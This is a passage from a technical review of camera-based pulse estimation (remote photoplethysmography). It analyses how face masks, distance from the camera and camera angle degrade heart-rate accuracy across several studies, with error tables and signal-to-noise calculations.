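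A face covering makes a pulse estimate less accurate in three ways. It leaves fewer skin pixels to average. If the method still reads the covered area, it treats cloth or plastic as skin. The covering can also cause the software that locates facial landmarks to misplace them.

The averaging rule gives a rough comparison of the first two. In the earlier example, hiding half of the pixels lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 7.1 if the program drops the covered pixels. If it keeps them, the ratio falls to 5, because the pulse in the average is halved while the noise stays the same. This assumes that the cloth never changes colour. A real mask would probably lower the ratio further, because it moves with the jaw and changes brightness as the head tilts, often by more than a heartbeat changes the skin.

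Accuracy also depends on which part of the face is covered. In *The role of face regions in remote photoplethysmography*, Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025) reviewed 70 studies and found that the forehead and cheeks were the most accurate regions for heart rate. A surgical mask covers much of the cheeks, and hair may cover the forehead.

### The first test on people in masks

Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Remote Pulse Estimation in the Presence of Face Masks*, made the first measurement of how masks affect camera-based pulse estimates. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they had filmed 86 people without masks in interviews of nearly 11 minutes, with some questions answered truthfully and others deceptively. During the pandemic, they filmed 61 other people, who each brought three of their own masks. Both groups sat one to two metres from the camera with a pulse sensor on a finger.

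The team compared older colour formulas, including CHROM and POS, with a neural network that turns 1.5-second clips of the face into a pulse wave. They used 64 of the unmasked people to train the network, 11 to choose its settings and 11 to test it. They also trained versions of the network on the same videos with synthetic masks drawn on, and tested all the methods on both unmasked and masked people. They repeated the work with two facial landmark tools, OpenFace and one by Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (the "Bulat tool" below).

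| Method | MAE, unmasked people (bpm) | MAE, masked people (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| CHROM | 3.48 | 12.59 |
| POS | 3.16 | 18.84 |
| Network, OpenFace | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Network, Bulat tool | 1.96 | 3.87 |
| Network, OpenFace, black masks in training | 2.06 | 3.81 |
| Network, Bulat tool, black masks in training | 2.03 | 3.71 |
| Network, OpenFace, patterned masks in training | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| Network, Bulat tool, patterned masks in training | 2.30 | 3.36 |

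CHROM did worse on masked people than you would think from its error of 12.59 bpm alone. The correlation between its estimates and the true heart rates dropped from 0.93 to 0.02, so its estimates no longer distinguished fast heart rates from slow ones. Always reporting a typical heart rate might have worked as well. The plain network's error rose by 82 per cent with OpenFace, but its correlation was still 0.79.

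The masked and unmasked groups were made up of different people, and the unmasked result rests on just 11 people. The tasks differed too. The masked people talked for two minutes, turned towards six targets for half a minute, and then sat still for another half minute. Turning the head makes the pulse harder to read and sitting still makes it easier, so it is hard to say whether the tasks exaggerated or understated the mask's effect. Filming the same people with and without a mask would have settled this. Drawing synthetic masks onto the footage of the 11 unmasked people would nearly have settled it, but Speth and colleagues report no such test.

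### The same faces with a mask drawn on

The 2024 study by Nguyen and colleagues fills that gap. They took videos from seven public collections and located the face before drawing a mask on it, so the mask couldn't cause errors in the landmark software. They then painted the masked area black and used only the remaining skin. For the colour formulas, this step removes the error caused by including the mask in the measurement, so the error that remains comes mainly from the lost skin.

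| Method and dataset | No mask (bpm) | Mask (bpm) | Mask area left out (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS, UBFC-rPPG | 2.74 | 4.72 | 2.91 |
| CHROM, UBFC-rPPG | 3.05 | 11.42 | 4.11 |
| POS, PURE | 1.25 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| POS, UCLA-rPPG | 3.06 | 6.84 | 7.26 |
| ContrastPhys, UBFC-rPPG | 3.72 | 12.63 | 9.89 |
| EfficientPhys, UBFC-rPPG | 7.73 | 30.68 | 54.67 |

On UBFC-rPPG, the mask raised POS's error by 1.98 bpm, but by only 0.17 bpm when the masked area was left out. CHROM's error rose by 8.37 bpm with the masked area included and 1.06 bpm without it. So on these videos, nearly all the added error came from averaging the mask in with the skin. CHROM's 8.37 bpm increase is also close to the one Speth and colleagues measured on real masks, so it is plausible that CHROM's signal there also came mostly from cloth.

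The other datasets don't follow this pattern. Leaving out the mask barely improved POS's pulse estimates on PURE and made them slightly worse on UCLA-rPPG, from which the team used videos of 98 people. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the skin above the mask was poorly lit or partly covered by hair in those videos, so losing the cheeks mattered more.

The last two rows of the table are neural networks, ContrastPhys and EfficientPhys. A colour formula doesn't care about the shape of the region it averages. A network that has learned from whole faces does, and a face with a black lower half is as foreign to it as a masked one. ContrastPhys recovered about 3 bpm from the blackening, while the error of EfficientPhys rose to 54.67 bpm, which is useless. Even sunglasses, which hide little of the skin that carries a good pulse, nearly doubled the error of EfficientPhys on UBFC-rPPG,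 to 14.42 bpm. (Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect of sunglasses as minimal. For POS, at 2.90 bpm, it was.)

These errors should only be compared within one study. *Non-Contact Heart Rate Measurement from Deteriorated Videos* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also used a version of EfficientPhys trained on UBFC-rPPG. Its error on unmasked UCLA-rPPG faces was 0.57 bpm, against 7.99 bpm in the 2024 study. The team prepared the videos differently in the two studies, for instance by keeping the background in 2023 and blacking it out in 2024. The gap of about 7 bpm is larger than most of the mask effects for POS. It may be another sign that this network performs badly on videos unlike those it was trained on.

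In 2023, too, a drawn mask greatly increased the network's error on UCLA-rPPG, from 0.57 to 13.13 bpm, while the error of POS rose from 1.46 to 2.92 bpm. But on videos of people at rest from a third dataset, UBFC-Phys, the mask changed both errors by at most 0.04 bpm, so a single figure for the effect of a mask would hide large differences between methods and datasets.

### Covering the mouth on purpose

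In two groups of videos in the 2023 study, POS was more accurate with the mask. Its error fell from 15.57 to 12.56 bpm when people gave a speech, and from 14.65 to 13.02 bpm when they did arithmetic aloud, probably because a still, white patch disturbs the average less than a moving mouth. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues reported one figure for all the UBFC-Phys tasks together, and the error rose slightly with the mask, from 13.69 to 14.46 bpm. With or without the mask, an error of about 13 bpm is too large for most purposes.

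Le, Huynh and Tran (2026), in *SKIA*, deliberately discarded the bottom 30 per cent of every face picture. On the 42 people in UBFC-rPPG, this lowered CHROM's error from 33.50 to 23.44 bpm and improved the pulse wave in 88 per cent of them. When they discarded the bottom half, the wave got worse in most people, presumably because this removed too much of the cheeks.

The starting error of 33.50 bpm is suspiciously high, since CHROM's error was about 3 bpm on much the same videos in the 2024 study. Le and colleagues averaged the whole rectangular picture, including any hair and background. Cutting off the bottom may therefore have helped partly by removing non-skin areas.

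A mask that changed from frame to frame to follow movement did badly in testing. The correlation with the true pulse wave fell from 0.35 to 0.15, because the average kept switching between different sets of pixels and the switching looked like a change of colour. The same could happen to any program that cuts out a real mask with an outline that shifts between frames. A steady outline that is slightly wrong may well work better than one that is right on average but jumps about.

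### Training on synthetic masks

Since blacking out the covered area doesn't restore a network's accuracy, an alternative is to train it on covered faces. Speth and colleagues did this by using facial landmarks to outline a mask, then filling it with either plain black or a randomly chosen texture. They shifted, turned and scaled the texture with the face from frame to frame so that it moved like a real patterned mask.

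With the Bulat tool, patterned masks lowered the error on masked people from 3.87 to 3.36 bpm, about a quarter of the way to the plain network's 1.96 bpm on unmasked people. Black masks helped less (3.71 bpm). This may be because a network can learn to ignore black without learning to ignore cloth in general, but the team didn't test this.

With OpenFace, training on either kind of synthetic mask didn't help. The plain OpenFace network had an error of 3.57 bpm on masked people, the lowest of any network trained without synthetic masks. The best network trained with them did only 0.21 bpm better, which could easily be due to chance.

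Speth and colleagues attribute the failure with OpenFace to landmark errors. OpenFace misplaced landmarks when people looked away from the camera, which they did often in the interviews, so the synthetic masks were sometimes misplaced too. A network trained on such videos learns to compensate for the wrong skin being covered. They also show OpenFace misplacing landmarks on people in real masks, so landmark errors can reduce accuracy in use as well as in training.

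The team made attention maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, to see what the networks had learned. The plain network relied on the centre of the face even when a mask covered it, so it was using the mask as if it were skin. The network trained on patterned masks relied on the forehead and the area around the eyes instead.

The maps also help explain why this second network did worse on bare faces (2.30 bpm against 1.96), where it made little use of the cheeks even though they were uncovered. However, the maps are only illustrations, since they show a few sample faces and the two networks used different landmark tools as well as different training videos.

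### Children in intensive care

For *Non-Contact Physiological Monitoring in Pediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ben Salah, Jouvet and Noumeir (2026) filmed 500 children aged from one month to 18 years at a hospital in Montreal. Many had oxygen masks, breathing tubes, tape or blankets covering parts of their faces. Recordings labelled with a measured pulse are scarce in intensive care, and only 200 of the patients had them, so most of the model's training had to work without these labels.

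1. The software cuts a clip of about four seconds into 12,544 small blocks and hides three quarters of them. The main network must reconstruct the hidden blocks from the visible ones.
2. From the same visible blocks it must also estimate the pulse wave. The target comes from a "teacher", an existing pulse network called PhysMamba, which gets the whole face.
3. A smaller network chooses which blocks to hide. Its reward grows with the main network's error, so it learns to hide the blocks that carry most of the pulse, mainly on the forehead and upper cheeks. The main network then has to find the pulse elsewhere.
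4. The videos get harder in three stages. Ordinary public videos come first, then videos with synthetic tubes, oxygen masks, tape, hands and blankets, and finally the unlabelled hospital recordings.
5. The team then turns off the hiding and trains the network on labelled recordings from 160 patients, with 40 others for the test. They repeated this five times with different groups of 40.

The finished network had an error of 3.2 bpm on the hospital videos, compared with 5.8 bpm for PhysFormer and 6.5 bpm for MTTS-CAN, both older networks. Ben Salah and colleagues also sorted the results by how much of the face was hidden.

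| Share of face hidden | New network (bpm) | PhysFormer (bpm) | MTTS-CAN (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 10–25% | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 25–70% | 3.8 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| Over 70% | 7.2 | 13.3 | 16.8 |

The new network has roughly half the error of PhysFormer in every row, including the first, where almost nothing covers the face. From the first row to the last, its error grows 3.1-fold, while the errors of PhysFormer and MTTS-CAN both grow 2.8-fold. The new network is more accurate for these patients overall, but covering the face multiplies its error by about as much as it does the other models' errors. Its error still rises by much less in absolute terms, 4.9 bpm against 8.5 for PhysFormer, which would matter to a nurse who relies on the reading.

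Two missing details make the table hard to judge. Ben Salah and colleagues don't report how many clips fall into each row, and the bottom row may come from a handful of children. (A separate figure in their text, 14.3 bpm for PhysFormer with more than half the face hidden, is also hard to square with the table, where it does better than that even with over 70 per cent hidden.)

They also don't report whether PhysFormer and MTTS-CAN were trained on any hospital recordings. The new network's error was 10.3 bpm before it was trained on labelled videos of 160 hospital patients. If PhysFormer reached 5.8 bpm without any hospital training, it was the better model on equal terms, and the new network's lead comes from the extra training data. If PhysFormer was trained on the same 160 patients, the new network is the better model.

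A smaller problem is that the network may have already been trained on most of its test patients, though without their pulse readings. The repeated tests together use each of the 200 labelled patients once. The team report that 460 of the 500 patients took part in the unlabelled training, which must then have included at least 160 of those 200. But they also write that they kept all 200 out, which would leave only 300 patients for that training.

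Comparisons between versions of the new network are better evidence of what helps with covered faces, because they don't depend on how the rivals were trained. When no blocks were hidden during training, the error was 8.4 bpm. Hiding three quarters of the blocks at random lowered it to 5.6, and letting the smaller network choose the blocks lowered it to 3.2. Random hiding therefore gave more than half of the improvement.

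The stage with synthetic tubes and masks also seems to have helped. Adding it lowered the hospital error from 10.3 to 6.8 bpm, and training on unlabelled hospital videos lowered it further to 3.2. On UBFC-rPPG faces with synthetic covers, the error was 5.4 bpm after the first stage, 3.1 after the second and 2.8 after the third. But some of the gain may come simply from more training, since each stage added many rounds, including 1,000 for the synthetic covers on top of the first 600. The first stage also included UBFC-rPPG videos, so those faces weren't new to the network.

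The error in the pulse estimate was 3.5 bpm for the 24 patients on a ventilator and 2.7 bpm for the 16 who were not. Tubes and tape on the face probably explain part of the difference, although ventilated children also differ in how ill they are.

### Filling in the hidden skin

Inpainting repairs the picture and leaves the pulse model unchanged. In 2023 Nguyen and colleagues used a simple form that works inwards from the edge of the mask. It gives each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels around it, adjusted for the direction in which the brightness was already changing. This fills the masked area with a smear of nearby skin.

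Inpainting more than halved EfficientPhys's error on masked UCLA-rPPG faces, from 13.13 bpm, but POS had a lower error on those faces without inpainting. On UBFC-rPPG, inpainting made EfficientPhys clearly more accurate than POS. POS gained little or nothing from inpainting.

That is about what one would expect, because the filled-in pixels are copies of skin the camera can already see. They contain that skin's pulse but add no new information, and they can't recover the skin under the cover. In a formula that averages skin, the copies only give some pixels extra weight. The repair is more useful to a network, seemingly because the filled-in picture resembles the whole faces it was trained on.

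A more realistic repair worked less well. For the 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained a generative network on face photographs to fill in the missing part of the face, then matched its colours to the visible skin. The resulting images scored about 19 per cent higher on a standard measure of similarity to the original, but the pulse estimates mostly did not improve. POS's error on masked faces fell from 4.72 to 3.64 bpm on UBFC-rPPG, where simply leaving out the masked area gave 2.91, but it rose from 2.04 to 5.26 on PURE and from 6.84 to 8.77 on UCLA-rPPG. EfficientPhys's error on UBFC-rPPG barely changed, from 30.68 to 29.86 bpm.

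A network that learns from still photographs is not trained to make the skin it fills in change color with the heartbeat. If it fills in the cheek slightly differently in each frame, it also adds its own flicker. A repaired face can therefore look natural even when no pulse can be read from it.

### Using the neck and body as well

If the face is covered, skin elsewhere may still be in view. Maleki, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *SkinMap*, trained a network to find all visible skin in a picture and give each part a weight. Their training pictures gave the forehead and cheeks a weight of

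$$P = 2(\cos\theta + 1)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the skin faces and the direction of the camera. Skin that faces the camera directly gets 4 and skin seen edge-on gets 2. The rest of the face gets 2, the neck and body get 1, and the eyes and mouth get nothing. The program then takes a weighted average of the colours and passes it to POS. It needs no landmarks in use, so a mask can't displace them.

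The team tested SkinMap on 20 people who sat still, talked, turned their heads quickly or had just exercised. During head turning, SkinMap had an error of 11.95 bpm, compared with 24.17 bpm for regions placed by landmarks. The landmark software failed to find a face in an average of 118 frames per video, about 13 per cent of a 30-second recording, while SkinMap always found skin.

Much of that advantage comes from avoiding landmarks, not from the extra skin or the weights. A plain average over the face had an error of 14.85 bpm, and an unweighted version of SkinMap had 13.45. With 20 people, each of these figures has a standard error of at least 2 bpm, so SkinMap's lead over both methods is uncertain. On UBFC-Phys, which has more people, SkinMap's error was only slightly lower than the plain average's, at 12.04 against 12.75 bpm for talking and 10.12 against 10.31 for arithmetic. On the team's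 own videos of people at rest, EfficientPhys had an error of 1.85 bpm, against 6.86 for SkinMap.

Nobody in these tests wore a mask. Talking and head turning are a different problem. The "under occlusion" benchmark in *MVRD-Bench* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise covers faces partly hidden by turning. *Time-Series U-Net with Recurrence for Noise-Robust Imaging Photoplethysmography* (2025) describes a pulse program with a special procedure for landmarks that are hidden by the head or leave the picture, which again deals mainly with movement. For a masked person, the neck would have to make up for the lost cheeks, but Maleki and colleagues weight it as the poorer source, and a scarf or high collar would cover it too.

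## How does distance from the camera reduce accuracy?

A face twice as far from the camera covers half as many pixels across and a quarter as many in total. By the averaging rule, this halves the signal-to-noise ratio of the pulse. This loss is gradual and may have little effect on a reading from someone who keeps still across a room. Accuracy can also drop abruptly when the software stops finding the face or a network receives a face smaller than it can handle. In experiments at ordinary indoor distances, these abrupt failures have reduced accuracy more than the gradual loss.

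### Counting pixels

A camera with a horizontal field of view of $\theta$ sees a strip of the room that is $2D\tan(\theta/2)$ wide at distance $D$, and it spreads its $N$ columns of pixels evenly over that strip. A face of real width $w$ therefore covers

$$\frac{N\,w}{2D\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels from side to side. The distance is in the denominator, so the width falls as $1/D$ and the area as $1/D^2$. The signal-to-noise ratio depends on the square root of the area, which brings it back to $1/D$.

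The table gives the results for an image 320 pixels wide, a field of view of 32 degrees and a face 15 cm wide. The last column uses a square of skin for the face and a ratio of 0.1 for each pixel, as in the earlier invented example of the averaging rule.

| Distance | Width of the view | Face width | One pixel covers | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 feet (0.9 m) | 0.52 m | 92 pixels | 1.6 mm | 9.2 |
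| 6 feet (1.8 m) | 1.05 m | 46 pixels | 3.3 mm | 4.6 |
| 10 feet (3.0 m) | 1.75 m | 27 pixels | 5.5 mm | 2.7 |

A ratio of 2.7 in a single frame is still easily high enough, because the software looks for a rhythm over hundreds of frames. So under steady light, the lost pixels alone shouldn't ruin a pulse reading at 10 feet.

Thermal models have a different problem, because they often need the temperature of one small spot. In this example, a nose 3.5 cm wide is about 21 pixels wide at 3 feet but only 6 at 10 feet, and the pixels along its edge mix the temperatures of the nose and cheek. This may partly explain why the thermal stress detector did so much worse beyond 9 feet.

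### When the loss is smaller or larger than 1/distance

The rule doesn't cover noise that the whole face shares, such as flicker from a lamp. If the face in the table (a pulse of 0.5 brightness steps and noise of 5 steps in each pixel) also had 0.1 steps of shared noise, the ratio would be 4.4 at 3 feet instead of 9.2, and 2.4 at 10 feet instead of 2.7. The ratio falls less with distance in this case, but only because it is already lower at 3 feet.

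The loss can be larger when the light comes from a laptop screen or a lamp beside the camera. Ceiling lamps may light a face about equally well anywhere in the room, but at twice the distance from a small lamp, each patch of skin receives roughly a quarter of the light. When photon noise dominates, a quarter of the photons in each pixel halves the signal-to-noise ratio again, so the ratio falls as $1/D^2$. Moving from 3 to 10 feet would then divide it by 11 instead of 3.3.

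Video compression can remove the pulse signal. To save space, the encoder discards small differences in colour, and many formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so a face 27 pixels wide has only about 14 colour values across. *A Study of Resolution-Aware Video Compression for Remote Photoplethysmography*, from the German university EAH Jena, is based on compressed and shrunken recordings of 11 people standing still about a metre from the camera, along with an existing set of videos treated the same way. Its supplement reports that under strong compression, the three colour channels rose and fell almost together, leaving hardly any of the colour difference that reveals a heartbeat.

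One of the five pulse methods tested, independent component analysis (ICA), works by mathematically separating the colour channels. It gave no valid heart rate in about 4 per cent of the recordings because the channels had become too alike. The other four methods still gave heart rates, but EAH Jena warns that these also became less accurate. Showing more skin in the picture wouldn't help much, because averaging over more skin can reduce noise but can't restore colour changes that the encoder has deleted.

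Finally, placement errors matter more when regions are small. If the software misplaces a region 20 pixels wide by one pixel, it replaces 5 per cent of the region with something else. For a region 4 pixels wide, the same error replaces 25 per cent. If the region also shifts from frame to frame, the movement adds flicker.

### A detector that stopped at 1.2 metres

*On Developing Facial Stress Analysis and Expression Recognition Platform* (Cacciatori, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2022) describes a webcam program, built for an online training course, that estimates stress directly from heart rate. The program calculates a pulse only if it finds a face that overlaps enough with a fixed box in the picture. It then amplifies brightness changes between about 24 and 240 cycles per minute and calculates the heart rate from them.

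The system did reasonably well close to the camera. Its average heart-rate estimate differed from an Apple Watch's by about 3 bpm in three videos, and from that of a finger or similar clip-on oximeter by about 1 bpm in three others. Beyond 1.2 metres, however, the face detector found no faces in images of 320 by 240 pixels. Changing the detector's settings didn't solve the problem, and a neural-network detector had the same limit.

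Cacciatori and colleagues don't give the camera's field of view. If it was 60 degrees, fairly typical for a webcam, a 15 cm face at 1.2 metres was about 35 pixels wide. By the averaging rule, a face that size could still give a usable pulse, but the detector had already failed.

To test the program at longer distances, the team removed the detector and recorded one video at 1.5 metres and one at 2 metres. The face now filled only about a tenth of the box, and the rest was background or clothing.

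| | Test at 1.5 m | Test at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Range of oximeter readings | 10 bpm | 13 bpm |
| Range of program readings | 32 bpm | 38 bpm |

The team also ran the program on background with nobody in view, and its readings varied about as much as they did with a person there. They concluded that the program was mostly reading the background. Two short tests can't reliably establish the size of the error at these distances, but the comparison with an empty background is convincing.

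Even a steady background would have diluted the pulse signal, as a mask does when a program averages its pixels with the skin's. When only a tenth of the box shows skin, averaging the skin pixels alone would give a signal-to-noise ratio about three times as high as averaging the whole box, if noise is independent between pixels.

In another test, with a movable camera, the program reported an average heart rate of 75 bpm for a person about 2 metres away whose true rate was 63. At one point it showed 90 when the true rate was about 60. A platform that treats a fast pulse as a sign of stress might well label that person stressed. With its detector switched on, the program would have given no reading, which is much safer.

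A higher-resolution image should extend the detector's range. If the detector needs a certain number of pixels across the face, an image 640 pixels wide would increase its range from 1.2 metres to about 2.4. Cacciatori and colleagues decided against this because larger images would slow the program. They add that higher resolution wouldn't correct the pulse reading, because the box would still be larger than the face. This applies only if the box has a fixed size, since a program that can find the face can also shrink the box to fit it.

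### Fifty metres with a zoom lens

With an optical zoom, researchers can keep the face large in the picture and test whether distance still matters when the number of pixels stays the same. Park and Hong (2022), in *Robust Pulse Rate Measurements from Facial Videos in Diverse Environments*, filmed three men indoors at seven distances from 1 to 50 metres, with six videos at each distance. They zoomed the webcam so that the face was always as large as in a smartphone video.

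Their program reads two patches on the cheeks, each 8 per cent as wide as the face. Without a zoom, these would soon become too small to use as the person moved away from the camera. With the 320-pixel camera from the worked example, each patch would be 7 pixels wide at 3 feet and 2 pixels wide at 10 feet.

The team report errors as a percentage of the true heart rate. The last column converts them to beats per minute for someone with a heart rate of 75 bpm.

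| Distance | Average error | At 75 bpm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.11% | 2.3 bpm |
| 5 m | 3.85% | 2.9 bpm |
| 15 m | 7.07% | 5.3 bpm |
| 20 m | 6.95% | 5.2 bpm |
| 25 m | 8.04% | 6.0 bpm |
| 30 m | 8.23% | 6.2 bpm |
| 50 m | 10.6% | 8.0 bpm |

With the zoom, increasing the distance from 1 to 5 metres added less than 1 bpm to the error, so distance hardly mattered within a normal room. From 1 to 50 metres, the error more than tripled, although the face stayed the same size in the picture. With only three men and six videos per distance, the small changes between distances in the table are unreliable, but the overall rise is probably real.

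Park and Hong blame the loss on their method's dependence on the cheeks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the zoom kept the cheek patches at the same size. Lost light is a more likely cause. A lens gathers light from a face in proportion to $d^2/D^2$, where $d$ is the diameter of its opening. Random variation in the number of photons grows only as the square root of that number, so the best possible signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

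$$\frac{d}{D}$$

for a given exposure time and brightness of the face. The number of pixels doesn't appear. Zooming in without a wider opening spreads the same light over more pixels, each of which receives less. This still helps the face detector, and it makes camera noise and compression less of a problem if the picture is bright enough, but it can't replace the missing photons. A long lens also magnifies any shaking of the camera.

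Error also grew with distance in an earlier experiment. In *Long-range non-contact imaging photoplethysmography*, Blackford, Estepp and colleagues (2016) filmed 22 people who kept still, using a much better camera than Park and Hong's webcam and a very long telephoto lens. The MAE for one-minute readings was 2.0 bpm at 25 metres, 4.1 at 50 and 10.9 at 100. The error at 50 metres is about half what Park and Hong's webcam would have for someone with a heart rate of 75 bpm, so equipment may matter as much as distance.

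Between 50 and 100 metres, the error rose 2.7-fold, although the $1/D$ rule predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio would only halve. One possible reason is that a program that reports the strongest frequency stays accurate until another rhythm becomes stronger than the pulse, and then it may suddenly be wrong by tens of beats per minute. If three quarters of the readings were within 1 bpm and the rest were off by 40, the average error would also be about 11 bpm.

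Blackford and colleagues suspected that too little light reached the sensor through the long lens. To test this, Blackford and Estepp (2017) filmed 27 people at distances up to 150 metres, in sunlight 5 to 33 times as bright as the indoor lighting (*Measurements of pulse rate using long-range imaging photoplethysmography and sunlight illumination outdoors*). The overall error was lower than indoors, which supports their suspicion, although the brighter light also let them use more frames per second and shorter exposures. The signal still got worse with distance, as expected if light is the limit, because sunlight strengthens the signal at every distance but doesn't stop it from weakening as the distance grows.

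Greater distance also makes single beats harder to detect before it affects the average heart rate. In *Non-contact transmittance photoplethysmographic imaging (PPGI) for long-distance cardiovascular monitoring*, Amelard, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2015) shone a light through the fingers of five of the authors and filmed them from the other side. The correlation with a contact pulse sensor was 0.72 when the camera was 20 cm from the light and 0.55 when it was 1.5 metres away. At the longer distance, they could still identify everyone's heart rate, but they could no longer clearly make out separate beats in some people. These figures don't apply to faces, which are very different from fingers lit from behind. But a stress model that relies on heart rate variability needs the timing of single beats, so it may also fail at a distance where the average heart rate is still correct.

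A fixed zoom works only for someone who stays in one place. For a person who walks towards or away from the camera, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a lens that zooms automatically to keep the skin area the same size in the image (*Robust Imaging Photoplethysmography in Long-Distance Motion*).

### Training on faces of several sizes

The zoom experiments used formulas rather than trained networks, so they tested long distances but not distances missing from training. In *Learning Motion-Robust Remote Photoplethysmography through Arbitrary Resolution Videos*, Li, Yu and Shi (2022) examined how small faces affect a network. They cropped the UBFC-rPPG videos to 128 by 128 pixels around the face, then shrank them to as little as 32 by 32 to imitate a distant person. They tested two existing pulse networks, PhysNet and PhysFormer, and a version of PhysNet with an added part that adjusts for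 face size.

| Size of the face picture | PhysNet (bpm) | PhysNet with size adjustment (bpm) | PhysFormer (bpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 2.38 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| 85 × 85 | 2.21 | 2.41 | not reported |
| 75 × 75 | 6.06 | 2.34 | not reported |
| 64 × 64 | 6.82 | 2.33 | 1.44 |
| 51 × 51 | 10.55 | 2.48 | not reported |
| 36 × 36 | 15.16 | 2.46 | not reported |
| 32 × 32 | 11.57 | 2.28 | 1.99 |

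PhysNet's error nearly tripled between 85 and 75 pixels because the model had a problem with the size of the picture. A weaker pulse can't be the main cause, since by the averaging rule that step lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only 12 per cent. In the other two columns, PhysFormer's error rose by only 0.63 bpm from the largest picture to the smallest and the adjusted PhysNet's error did not rise, so the pulse was still there.

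The size adjustment works as follows.

1. The network extracts a grid of features from each frame, whatever its size, and stretches or shrinks this to a fixed grid of 64 by 64.
2. It joins each position to its eight neighbours and adds two numbers that give the scaling in height and width. The network can then tell whether a position stands for many original pixels or few.
3. During training, the network receives the same clip at two sizes. Besides the usual penalties for a wrong pulse, it gets a penalty for any difference between its two answers, $0.1\,|Y_1 - Y_2|$, where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two predicted pulse waves.

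The error was about 3.8 bpm without the two scaling numbers and about 2.9 bpm without the penalty for differing answers, and in both cases it barely changed as the size fell from 128 to 64 pixels. The scaling numbers and the penalty therefore made the network more accurate at every size, but something else, perhaps the fixed grid or the mix of sizes in training, kept the error steady across sizes. The result is also sensitive to small design choices. When the team joined each position to a block of 5 by 5 neighbours instead of 3 by 3, the error on full-size faces rose from 2.41 to 5.48 bpm.

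Li and colleagues added a second part that tracks how the face moves between frames and aligns the frames. With both parts, PhysNet's error fell to about 1.6 bpm for pictures between 128 and 64 pixels. The gain was largest when the face changed size during a clip, as it would if someone walked away. When the picture shrank steadily from 128 to 64 pixels, plain PhysNet had an error of 10.73 bpm, higher than at either fixed size, while the version with both parts had an error of 1.86 bpm. The added parts also slowed processing, from 0.18 to 3.37 seconds on one small onboard computer.

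PhysFormer gained much less from the same two parts. Its error fell from 1.99 to 1.69 bpm at 32 pixels, but rose slightly, from 1.44 to 1.51 bpm, when the picture shrank from 64 to 32 pixels and grew back. Choosing a network that tolerates small faces may therefore achieve most of what the repair does.

These results probably understate how much distance reduces accuracy. Software usually shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging four pixels into one halves the independent noise in each remaining pixel, so the average over the whole face is no noisier than before. A face that is really far away sends less light into the lens, and averaging can't make up for that. The shrunken videos also keep the lighting, sharpness and steady background of a close-up. They are a good test of whether a network can handle small pictures, but they don't reliably show how much pulse signal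 is left at 10 feet.

The team also did not test sizes outside the training range. Both the training and test videos ranged from 128 to 32 pixels. In the worked example, a face at 10 feet is 27 pixels wide, which is smaller than the smallest picture. Training on some sizes and testing on smaller ones would have shown whether the adjusted network works at new sizes or only at those used in training.

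Another possible remedy is super-resolution, which uses a network to turn a small, coarse picture into a larger, more detailed one. Li and colleagues object that these networks are designed mainly to make pictures look good, not to preserve the pulse signal, though they didn't test one. Their objection is reasonable because the added detail is based on faces in the training data, not on new measurements of the face being filmed. Enlarged faces might still help a detector or a network that can't handle small pictures, just as filling in a mask helped some networks but not the colour formulas.

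## How much does an unfamiliar camera angle cost?

A camera on a wall, shelf or dashboard seldom points straight at the face. In *Camera Viewpoint Effects on Remote Photoplethysmography*, Oppelt, Venkata Raman and colleagues filmed 49 people from six directions at once and found that pulse networks made errors 20 to 27 per cent larger from the side than from the front. In *Gaze into the Heart*, Egorov, Zubkova and colleagues (2025) filmed 600 people and found that side-view errors were 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as front-view errors for networks, and more than four times as large for POS. Much of this difference probably comes from how the teams trained and tested their methods rather than from the angle itself.

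### What a side camera sees

A side camera sees less skin. As a rough model, take the face to be part of an upright cylinder with usable skin from 70 degrees left of the nose to 70 degrees right. To a camera at an angle $\varphi$ from the front, a strip of skin at an angle $\alpha$ looks narrower by the factor $\cos(\alpha-\varphi)$. Adding up all the strips in view gives a visible area proportional to $2\sin 70^\circ$ from the front and, once the camera is more than 20 degrees round, to

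$$1+\sin(70^\circ-\varphi).$$

| Camera angle | Visible skin | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.00 |
| 45° | 76% | 0.87 |
| 90° | 35% | 0.59 |

The last column applies the averaging rule. A full side view lowers the ratio about as much as moving the camera from 1 metre to 1.7 metres away. That loss should be tolerable when the person is sitting still.

The drop in diffuse light in the reflection model is largely the same loss as the drop in pixel count. When a patch of an ideal matte surface turns 60 degrees away, the camera receives half as much light from it because the patch covers half as many pixels, each as bright as before.

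The loss may be larger on real skin. *Source-Detector Geometry Analysis of Reflective PPG by Measurements and Simulations* used an artificial skin sample and a computer simulation to study sensors that shine light into skin and collect what comes back. As the detector tilted further from the perpendicular, the light it collected had travelled less deeply through the tissue. If the same holds for a camera half a metre or more away, light that leaves the skin at a slant has passed through less blood, so the pulse signal is weaker in every pixel. Glare also increases at such angles and weakens the signal further.

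The direction of the lamp matters too, because light from a lamp in front of the person strikes the skin facing a side camera at a slant. The brightness of that skin is proportional to $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the light and the perpendicular to the skin, so a small head rotation $\delta$ (in radians) changes the brightness by a fraction of about $\delta\tan\theta$. A rotation of 0.2 degrees hardly changes the brightness when the light arrives head-on, but changes it by 0.35 per cent at 45 degrees and by nearly 1 per cent at 70 degrees, which is as large as the pulse signal.

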